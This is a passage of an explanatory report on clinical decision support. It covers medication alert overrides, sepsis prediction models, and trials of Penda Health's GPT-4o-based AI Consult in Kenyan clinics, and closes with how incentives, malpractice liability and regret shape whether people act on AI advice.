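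If one alert in 12 identifies a true case, a doctor who dismisses every alert will be right 11 times in 12, but that does not make dismissing them sensible. If checking an alert takes two minutes, finding one true case takes 24 minutes on average. That time is well spent if the condition can kill and early treatment works. It is not worthwhile if the doctor would have spotted the case anyway, or if the alert is about a drug combination that rarely causes harm.

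Each new alert can also draw clinicians' attention away from the others. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more of them per patient visit. A hospital committee that considers one proposed alert at a time can easily miss this effect.

### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

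*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. Reviewers who checked the overrides against patients' charts and guidelines judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The five studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

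The wide range partly reflects the kind of alert. In one outpatient study in the review, clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. So clinicians wrongly dismissed about six of every 100 allergy warnings and 69 of every 100 kidney warnings.

Allergy warnings are often unnecessary because the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. Other alerts seem to have almost no value. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts about 20 medications whose warnings doctors often overrode, and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. The researchers chose these medications because they suspected the warnings were poor, so the figure does not apply to alerts in general.

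Some overrides only postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 59.6% of the time. The most common reason they gave was that they would measure the blood pressure again, followed by plans to review the chart or talk to the patient. Some of these clinicians may have followed the advice later. Clinicians often don't explain their overrides. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that at two Saudi hospitals that generated 4.4 million alerts, clinicians overrode 95% and gave no reason for 37.7%.

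Before a hospital hides the alerts that clinicians dismiss most often, someone needs to judge whether a sample of the overrides was justified. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a machine-learning model that predicted which alerts doctors would override with 91–96% accuracy. A hospital could use such a model to choose which alerts to hide, but one trained on the outpatient clinicians' behavior would hide the kidney warnings along with the allergy ones.

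### Effects on care

Despite the overrides, decision support does improve care a little on average. In *Computerised Clinical Decision Support Systems and Absolute Improvements in Care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled 108 studies with about 1.2 million patients and found that decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. A quarter of the studies reported gains of 10 points or more, but the researchers could not establish what set those studies apart. In the trials that measured clinical results, such as blood pressure control, the median gain in the share of patients reaching the target was only 0.3 points.

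Trials in kidney disease show a similar pattern. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 randomized trials, mostly of systems that apply fixed rules. Adherence ranged from 17% to 74% in the five studies that measured it. Clinicians blamed alert fatigue, lack of time and lack of training, among other things.

Four of the trials measured whether doctors adjusted drug doses to the patient's kidney function. The dose was appropriate 53% of the time with decision support and 34% without it. After weighting the trials, Ismail and colleagues estimate that decision support makes an appropriate dose 1.76 times as likely. But the trials differed so much that the average is a poor guide to what another hospital should expect. The 95% prediction interval for the effect in a new setting runs from 0.75 to 4.14, so decision support could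 make an appropriate dose anywhere from 25% less likely to about four times as likely. The effects on kidney function, heart disease and survival were unclear.

Alerts can have a worthwhile effect even when doctors usually don't follow them. In one trial, doctors prescribed appropriately 17% of the time with alerts, about three times the 5.7% rate without them, though most of their prescriptions were still inappropriate.

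### Two sepsis systems

Sepsis is well suited to automatic warnings because it needs urgent treatment and its early signs resemble those of other illnesses. Two sepsis warning systems, the Epic Sepsis Model and TREWS, show what can go wrong before and after an alert appears.

Epic, which makes electronic health records, supplied its sepsis prediction model to hundreds of hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Even if clinicians had followed every alert, the model could not have helped the patients it missed. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, and only 183, or about one in 38,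 involved sepsis that clinicians had not treated in time.

*Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes After Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Roy Adams, Katharine Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. For 4,220 of these patients, a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. After adjusting for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in this group than among the other 2,657. If prompt responses caused the whole difference, responding just as quickly to the others would have saved about 88 more lives.

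The study cannot establish that they did, because nobody assigned the response times at random. Clinicians may have responded fastest to patients with textbook symptoms, who may also have been easier to treat. Slow responses may have been more common on understaffed wards, where other parts of care suffered too. The researchers could adjust for the severity of illness in patients' records, but not for everything a nurse or doctor noticed at the bedside.

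Even if prompt treatment saved lives, the software may not have caused all of the benefit. Some of the clinicians who responded quickly were probably about to treat the patient anyway. The comparison is between fast and slow responses to TREWS, and all the patients were in hospitals that had it. It also leaves out the patients without sepsis whom TREWS flagged, some of whom may have received antibiotics they did not need. A hospital group could measure the effect of the system itself by switching it on in different wards in random order and comparing all the patients, with and without alerts.

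The two studies also cannot show that TREWS is better than Epic's model. The study of Epic's model measured how well it predicted sepsis, while the TREWS study measured how patients fared when clinicians responded quickly. The studies took place in different hospitals, and neither ran both systems on the same patients. They do suggest that a hospital should check both how many untreated cases its system finds and how soon clinicians act on them.

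### Who follows an alert

Adherence can vary widely between clinicians in ways that an average rate doesn't show. *Automating eligibility assessment and enrollment for sugammadex administration* (Gabel, Murray and colleagues, 2026) studied an alert at two University of California, Los Angeles hospitals. The alert identified surgical patients at high risk of breathing problems and recommended sugammadex, a drug that reverses the muscle relaxants used in anesthesia. Of 10,592 eligible patients, 51.2% received the drug through the alert.

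Adherence depended on who was in the operating room:

| Anesthesia team | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Senior physician, nurse anesthetist and resident | 57.4% |
| Senior physician and nurse anesthetist | 56.9% |
| Senior physician and resident | 52.6% |
| Senior physician alone | 42.2% |

Among senior physicians working alone, individual adherence rates fell into two clusters, one below 30% and one above 65%, so the group's average of 42.2% describes few of them. A training course for everyone would be largely wasted on those who already follow the alert, and would help the others only if it addressed their reasons for not following it. Gabel and colleagues did not record those reasons.

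They attribute the higher adherence of full teams to collaborative decision-making, but a larger team also has more people to respond to an alert and order a drug. Adherence was higher in longer operations and lower in those delayed by staffing problems, which fits an explanation based on time and attention. Teams were also not assigned at random, so the operations may have differed between teams.

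The study also undercounted how often physicians followed the recommendation. It needed to track its own supply of sugammadex, so physicians had to order the drug from the pharmacy through the alert. The researchers counted physicians who took it from an ordinary dispensing cabinet instead as not adhering. In many of the apparent refusals, therefore, the patient received the recommended drug but the physician skipped the extra step.

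## A language-model advisor in Kenyan clinics

Few studies of decision support measure the quality of the advice, what clinicians do with it and what happens to patients. Researchers have measured all three at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. During a visit, Penda's advisor, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to check the clinician's notes for mistakes.

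Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a year's internship. Clinical officers treat everything from colds to chest pain, often without a senior colleague to consult.

### The first version

Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button in the patient's electronic record to ask for feedback. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits and often did not follow correct feedback. Average use was much lower in the first eight months. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits in that period, with the rate rising from 4% to 47%.

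Clinicians mainly asked for help with difficult cases. As with the abdominal pain program, they saw less need to check diagnoses they were sure of. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommend looking for alternatives to a tool that gives advice only on request.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 uses of the first version. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of them, but in 62% the clinicians changed nothing in response. The physicians had safety concerns about the clinician's first notes in 547 cases, and the advice reduced a risk in only 118.

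In 115 cases, the AI's response included a potentially harmful recommendation, and clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 67 (58%). They may have been more willing to adopt bad advice than good, but nearly half of the harmful responses recommended an unsuitable drug, and a specific prescription may be easier to copy than a suggestion to reconsider the diagnosis. The reviewers found no patients harmed as a result.

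### The redesign

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, it sends the notes so far to the model. A green checkmark means the model found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up signals a serious concern, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to act on.

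Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but the AI tool displayed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

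Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the checks right. It first considered running them when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often told the patient the plan and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the checks earlier. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

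Penda also adjusted the thresholds to prevent alert fatigue. In testing, the model raised red alerts for so many missing details of the patient's history that clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically. Penda relaxed the thresholds for these details but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. It also stopped the model from recommending tests that its clinics did not offer, and fixed a fault that set off another check on a half-written note when a clinician acknowledged a red alert.

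When many clinicians began using the tool at once, its responses slowed so much that they arrived too late. Penda rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. Because responses had to arrive in time, Penda also prioritized speed over the extra ability of slower reasoning models.

### The 2025 study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. From March onward, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

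The tool prevented about one treatment error per 14 visits. Given the 13% reduction, this implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. This makes the error rates less certain but doesn't obviously favor either group.

OpenAI paid for the study, employed seven of its authors, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Random assignment and blinded ratings reduce the risk of bias. The team published its analysis code but not the patient data.

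Patients' own reports were less clear. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients responded.

### Visits left in red

Penda measured whether clinicians acted on the advice mainly by the *left-in-red rate*, the share of visits in which the model's last response in at least one category, such as diagnosis or treatment, was red. Penda could also calculate this rate for the control group, because the tool checked those clinicians' notes and recorded its responses without showing them.

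The rate started at 35–40% in both groups. In the first month, it was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts (the AI group) than among those who could not (the control group). Penda then appointed peer champions in each clinic, offered individual coaching and told clinicians how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

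Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda was also making the tool faster and more reliable. Early in the first month, red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, so some clinicians who seemed to ignore the AI may never have seen its warnings. In one case, the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen for an infant, who later died. The investigators could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts.

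The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards, and the reduction in diagnostic errors rose from 6% to 16%. But the first-month estimates are imprecise, and the reduction in errors in choosing tests was slightly smaller after the first month.

Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert, so the ideal left-in-red rate is above zero. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians in the AI group had a rate of zero, which suggests that they were complying with every serious alert, whether or not it was correct.

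Clinicians can also turn a red alert green by writing a better note without changing the patient's treatment. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have adapted their notes to suit a language model.

### The model-implementation gap

Korom and colleagues define the *model-implementation gap* as "the chasm between model capabilities and real-world implementation" and call it the most critical bottleneck in health AI. The term describes an adoption gap in health care from the developer's point of view. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) goes further, stating that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor."

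Penda's experience supports the first claim better than the second. The left-in-red rate fell by about half while the underlying model stayed the same, so there was an adoption gap to close. But the model also missed many errors, which better adherence would not have corrected. Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the model's last response about treatment was green. Its colors had no clear relationship with errors in choosing tests, which physicians found in 29% of visits left in red, 33% of those left in yellow and 31% of those left in green.

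### The randomized trial

The 2025 study could not show whether patients became healthier. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues set out to test this in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial published in June 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

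The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which describes only the adjusted result.

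The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects if the two groups saw patients in different places. In this invented example, the AI reduces failures at both clinics, but most patients in the AI group go to the clinic where failures are more common.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
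| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The trial groups were uneven in the same way. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, or staff there were better at detecting them, the raw totals would make the AI look worse than it was. The adjustment also stops a few busy officers with unusual results from dominating the comparison.

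The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is fragile because there were fewer than two failures per clinical officer. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the AI, but they are not independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 49.4% of the responses definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% mostly so, for a total of 91.8%. They rated 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and were neutral about the rest. They then judged whether the clinician was justified in following or departing from the advice.

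| Clinician's response | Alerts | Decision judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 (19.5%) | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 (57.3%) | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 (23.2%) | 18 (8%) |

The panel judged 71.6% of the decisions unjustified. In most of these, the clinician followed only part of the advice. A hospital that counted partial adherence as success would report a 77% success rate and overlook most of the decisions the panel criticized.

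The panel may have been too harsh on the clinicians. It saw the written record, which might not mention that a patient could not afford a test or had refused it. The reviewers also knew what the AI had recommended, which may have influenced their view of the case.

Advice can also be appropriate without being very useful. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest were rarely wrong. For example, an alert about a missing detail in the notes may be correct but make no difference to the patient.

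### Why the trial found no clear benefit

Agweyu and colleagues call the tool in the trial almost identical to the one in the 2025 study, although EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) describes them as separate systems. If the tools are almost identical, differences in the software probably do not explain why one study found fewer errors and the other found no clear benefit to patients.

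The trial was too small to detect the benefit suggested by the 2025 study. If AI Consult reduced treatment failures by 13%, as it did treatment errors in that study, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75% of patients. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Under their other assumptions, including an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, detecting the smaller fall would require about 139,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave Michigan Public the same figure for a trial that could detect a meaningful difference.

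The trial's estimate of the effect runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. This range includes both 2.5 fewer failures and no effect, so the result is compatible with the 2025 findings but doesn't confirm them.

Treatment rarely failed, even though the physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of the visits. One reason is that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A patient who gets a needless antibiotic for a cold will usually be well within two weeks. Other mistakes, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, can take years to cause harm, so a 14-day follow-up will miss them.

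Low adherence probably reduced the benefit. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement for using the tool, because they wanted to see how it performed in routine care. The median visit in the 2025 study took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, whereas the median in the trial was 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians in the trial may have put less effort into responding to the advice, although the two studies may also have measured time differently.

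But low adherence cannot explain the result by itself. If partly following an alert brings half of its benefit, clinicians in the trial obtained about 48% of what the red alerts offered, and full adherence would have roughly doubled the effect. Even if full adherence doubled the expected benefit from 2.5 to 5 fewer failures per 1,000, detecting this would take about 32,000 patients, more than three times as many as the trial had. Low adherence does make the trial's limited size a bigger problem, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it.

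The control group may also have benefited from the AI. The trial began in the same network of clinics four days after the 2025 study ended. During that study, the share of visits in which the model's *first* response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes. If some of them were in the control group, they may have kept their new habits.

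AI Consult may have improved the records without improving care. Physicians rated the AI group's notes better in every respect, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so a note could include the right advice even if the clinician never gave it to the patient.

Measures that depend less on how well clinicians write showed little improvement. Among patients with a fever who received antibiotics or might have needed them, clinicians treated 42% correctly with the AI and 46% without it, but there were only 315 such patients. In a much larger group of 5,582 adults, clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of those seen with the AI and 5.5% of those seen without it. The confidence interval largely rules out a substantial increase in diagnoses.

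Some evidence does suggest that the tool helped. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, nearly four times the $0.04 cost of running the model, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong medication less often.

Treatment failures were probably too rare for a trial of this size to detect a modest benefit. That would have been a problem even if every improvement in the notes reflected better care, and the prescribing and blood pressure results give reason to doubt that all of them did. A larger trial with the same measures might find a small effect without showing how much more benefit was possible.

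### A trial that could decide

A better trial could randomly assign clinicians to three groups. One would see no alerts, one would see only the alerts, and one would see the alerts and receive the coaching and individual feedback that Penda used in 2025. If the coached group followed more of the advice and treated patients better than the alerts-only group, that would show that low adherence had limited the benefit.

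The trial should concentrate on patients at higher risk of serious harm, such as infants with a fast heart rate or adults with chest pain. The researchers would have to select them by age, symptoms and vital signs on arrival. Selecting visits by the AI's alerts would bias the comparison, because clinicians who use the tool learn to avoid triggering alerts.

This would make the trial much smaller. If treatment failed for 4% of these patients without the AI, and the AI prevented 18% of the failures, comparing two of the groups would take about 32,000 patients. The 18% is the reduction in treatment errors that Korom and colleagues found in visits with a red alert about treatment. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so recruiting that many patients might be feasible, though following up with all of them by telephone would be expensive.

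To tell whether care improved or only the records did, the researchers should also measure things that a clinician cannot improve by rewriting a note. They could check which drugs the pharmacy dispensed, ask patients soon after the visit what the clinician had told them, and have someone other than the clinician measure the blood pressure of patients with hypertension three months later. If the notes improved and none of these measures did, coaching clinicians to clear more red alerts would mostly improve the notes rather than the care.

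## Incentives, liability and blame in organizations

A clinician at Penda who acts on a red alert may have to examine the patient again or explain a change of plan, while the patient gets most of the benefit. Economists call this a *split incentive*, meaning that the person who has to act bears the burden and others gain. Split incentives can stop an organization from acting on advice that everyone in it believes.

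Suppose an AI recommends a new staff schedule that would save a hospital $10,000. The ward manager agrees with it, but setting it up would take an unpaid weekend, which the manager would not give up for less than $400. If the manager's bonus is 1% of any savings, the manager would gain only $100 and so keeps the old schedule. Let *G* be the organization's gain, *s* the share of it that goes to the person who has to act, and *c* the cost to that person in dollars, including any risk of blame. Acting is worthwhile overall if *G* > *c*, but the person acts only if *sG* > *c*. Better advice does little to close this gap. The schedule would have to save more than $40,000 for the manager to adopt it, whereas an extra payment of just over $300 would be enough now.

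### A cutting die in Pakistan

*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) studied such a conflict in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes about 30 million soccer balls a year. Workers there use metal dies to cut the balls' hexagons and pentagons from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers invented a die that cuts more pentagons from each sheet. They estimated that it would lower total costs by about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%, and that the median firm would recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

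In May 2012 researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed the cutters how to use it. Fifteen months later, only five of these firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it. When the researchers asked the others why, 10 of the 18 that answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it.

More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed them down, at least while they learned to use it. At worst it doubled the time needed for the pentagons, which take up about a third of cutting time. A cutter whose piece rate stayed the same would then earn 25% less per hour and get nothing for the leather saved. The median firm could have paid its cutters for all the extra time and still lowered its costs by 0.82%, but only one firm reported changing wages because of the die.

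Some cutters also misled the owners. One told the owner that the die yielded only two to four extra pentagons per sheet, after privately telling the research team that it yielded 10 to 12. The owner then watched the cutter use the die, and the firm later adopted it. In firms like this one, the advice failed because the person who knew it was good had a reason to hide that.

Atkin and colleagues use a simple model to explain why an owner would listen to a cutter with such an obvious interest. The owner and the cutter agree about a new die that is slower and saves nothing, and about one that is faster. They disagree only about a die that is slower but saves material. An owner who cannot tell these dies apart does better by following the cutter's advice than by ignoring it, and so turns down the die that saves material. A company that asks its staff whether an AI advisor is any good has the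 same problem if using it would take more of their time or reduce their income.

In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. At 15 firms, they explained the conflict to the owner and offered one cutter ($150) and one printer ($120) a bonus of about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the die. The other 16 firms got only a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 in the bonus group had adopted it, and none of the 13 in the other group had.

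The bonuses were small compared with the die's benefit, which was about $413 a month for the median firm. The sample was small, but chance would not easily produce a difference this large. The experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the money, because owners in the bonus group also heard about the conflict and could watch the die in use.

An earlier innovation supports the researchers' explanation. In 1994 firms in Sialkot began using a die that cut two pentagons at once, which made piece-rate workers faster. All 14 owners who remembered how long adoption took said it was less than six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

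Owners could themselves have offered a bonus for using the new die. When the researchers asked owners why they had not, the most common answer was that workers would expect more such payments in future. Cutters overwhelmingly felt it was not their place to suggest changes to their pay.

### Free energy audits

The US Department of Energy has long paid teams of engineering students and faculty to visit small and medium-sized factories and recommend ways to save energy. Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, studied 38,920 of these recommendations, made to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000. The average project would cost $7,400 and save an estimated $5,600 a year. The plants adopted 53% of the projects.

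The rejected projects tended to cost more up front for each dollar saved. Together they would have cost $186 million and saved $117 million a year, while the adopted ones cost $103 million and saved $100 million a year. Managers also gave more weight to costs than to savings. A 10% higher cost reduced the chance of adoption about 40% more than 10% higher savings raised it. The typical plant behaved as if a project had to pay for itself within about 1.2 years. For a ten-year project, that means demanding a return of about 80% a year.

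Plants adopted only 65–70% of even those projects that would pay for themselves almost immediately. Changes to operations, such as scheduling and maintenance, were cheap and paid back in less than a year on average, but plants adopted only half of them. Anderson and Newell suggest that these changes may have had costs that the auditors did not count, such as temporary shutdowns.

Of 12,147 rejected projects with a recorded reason, plants turned down only 2.4% because they disagreed with the recommendation. The total rises to at most 18% if it includes projects they called impractical, not worthwhile or too low in return. The most common reason, at 27%, was that the plant was still considering the project. Other reasons included a lack of staff to carry it out and a lack of cash.

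This is weaker evidence of split incentives than the soccer-ball experiments, because the records do not show who in each plant would have done the work and who would have gained. The auditors may also have been too optimistic. Anderson and Newell cite other energy programs in which actual savings were typically 50–80% of the predictions. If a project saved only half of what the auditors predicted, its payback period would rise from 1.3 years to 2.6, and a cautious manager might have been right to refuse. Firms may adopt more thorough advice more often. Perkins and Maxwell, in *Energy audit impacts delivering sustained savings*, report adoption rates of over 65% at sites that received detailed, "investment grade" audits, although firms that get such audits may already be more willing to act on them.

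In both countries, all the rejected advice involved giving up pay, cash or staff time immediately for a benefit that came later or went to someone else.

### When standard care is the safe choice

For a doctor, the cost of acting on advice may be the risk of a lawsuit. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor's care caused harm and fell below the *standard of care*, meaning what a competent doctor would have done in the same situation. There are four cases:

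| | Patient does well | Patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the AI | No claim | The doctor can point to the AI's advice, but may have to defend a departure from standard care |
| Doctor rejects the AI | No claim, even if the doctor was lucky | The patient's lawyer can point to advice that the doctor dismissed |

Since only harmed patients sue, a doctor's legal risk is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of being held liable for it. Suppose standard treatment harms 5% of patients, and an AI recommends an unusual treatment that harms 4%. If courts would hold the doctor liable for 20% of the harms from standard treatment and 40% of those from the unusual one, the doctor's legal risk is 1% with standard treatment and 1.6% with the AI's. The doctor therefore takes less legal risk by choosing the treatment that harms more patients. The AI's treatment would have to harm fewer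 than 2.5% of patients to be safer for the doctor too.

Many legal scholars expected jurors to treat doctors in roughly this way. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this expectation in an online experiment with a representative sample of 2,000 people. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* summarizes the result as a "follow both" rule, in which people considered both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI. Rejecting unusual AI advice and giving standard care instead did not protect doctors.

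A doctor can follow both the AI's advice and standard care when the two agree, but has to depart from one when the AI recommends something unusual. If jurors blame the doctor equally for either departure, the treatment that harms fewer patients is also the safer one for the doctor. But doctors act on what they expect courts to do, and one who has heard only the scholars' warnings may still stick to standard care. Mock jurors are also an imperfect guide, because most malpractice claims settle before trial and real jurors hear from expert witnesses.

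### Missing what the AI found

Rejecting an AI's advice can be riskier for a doctor than never having had an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed a brain bleed, and notably more did when the AI had found it.

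Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. In cases where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third.

Error rates matter because a trial presents an unrepresentative case. If one alert in 12 is correct, as in the earlier example of a warning system, a radiologist may rightly dismiss 11 false alarms, but a jury will hear only about the correct alert that the radiologist ignored. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to order further tests after every alert, even though most are false.

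How a hospital organizes the work also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which mock jurors considered the same hypothetical case as in Bernstein's earlier study. A radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice, before and after seeing the AI's result, instead of once, even though the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. A hospital might therefore pay for a second reading because it looks careful, whether or not it catches more bleeds.

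### Dividing liability between a platform and its doctors

An online medical service can decide by contract how much of the loss from an error its doctors bear. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models how doctors would respond. They can quickly confirm the AI's diagnosis, which takes five minutes and is right 90% of the time, or make their own, which takes ten minutes and is right 95% of the time. A doctor who bears a share θ of the loss *L* from each error chooses quick confirmation if

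*k*ᵢ − *k*ₐ ≥ θ*L*(*h* − *q*)

The left side is the extra effort of an independent diagnosis, in dollars. On the right, *h* is the accuracy of an independent diagnosis and *q* is the accuracy of quick confirmation. If the extra effort is worth $60, an error costs $2,000 and *h* − *q* is 0.05, doctors diagnose independently only if they bear more than 60 ÷ (2,000 × 0.05), or 60%, of the loss. The platform minimizes its own costs by setting their share at 40%, so they just confirm the AI's recommendation.

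This arrangement is bad for patients. In Xiao's model, with 50 patients an hour, independent diagnosis would prevent errors worth $5,000 an hour (2.5 errors). It would require four more doctors, at a total of $800 an hour, and patients would wait somewhat longer. But to get independent diagnoses, the platform would have to make its nine doctors bear more than 60% of the losses, which would cost it over $8,100 an hour in legal work, administration and keeping doctors from leaving. Xiao chose the figures to allow either way of working to be optimal, so they illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate its size.

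The model assumes that a careful doctor is more accurate than the AI. If quick confirmation were more accurate, the right side of the formula would be negative, and doctors would choose quick confirmation whatever their share of the loss, because it would be easier and safer. Liability discourages doctors from following a more accurate AI only if they face more blame for an error made by following it than for one made in the usual way, as in the example of the unusual treatment.

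### Regret and reputation

Employees may have to explain a bad result to a boss or a client, even if most will never face a jury. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new consultant writing a market report. The consultant sees that others in the firm usually ask a senior analyst, or usually ask an AI tool, and then does either the same or the opposite. The client is disappointed with the report. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would regret the decision. The averages below combine the groups who observed colleagues with those who observed a manager.

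| | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually ask the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant asked the AI | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Consultant asked the analyst | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Using the AI led to more regret than asking the analyst under either norm, though the gap was smaller when using the AI was normal. Going by these averages, someone who wanted to avoid regret would ask the analyst even in a firm where everyone else used the AI. Whether the norm came from colleagues or from a manager made no clear difference.

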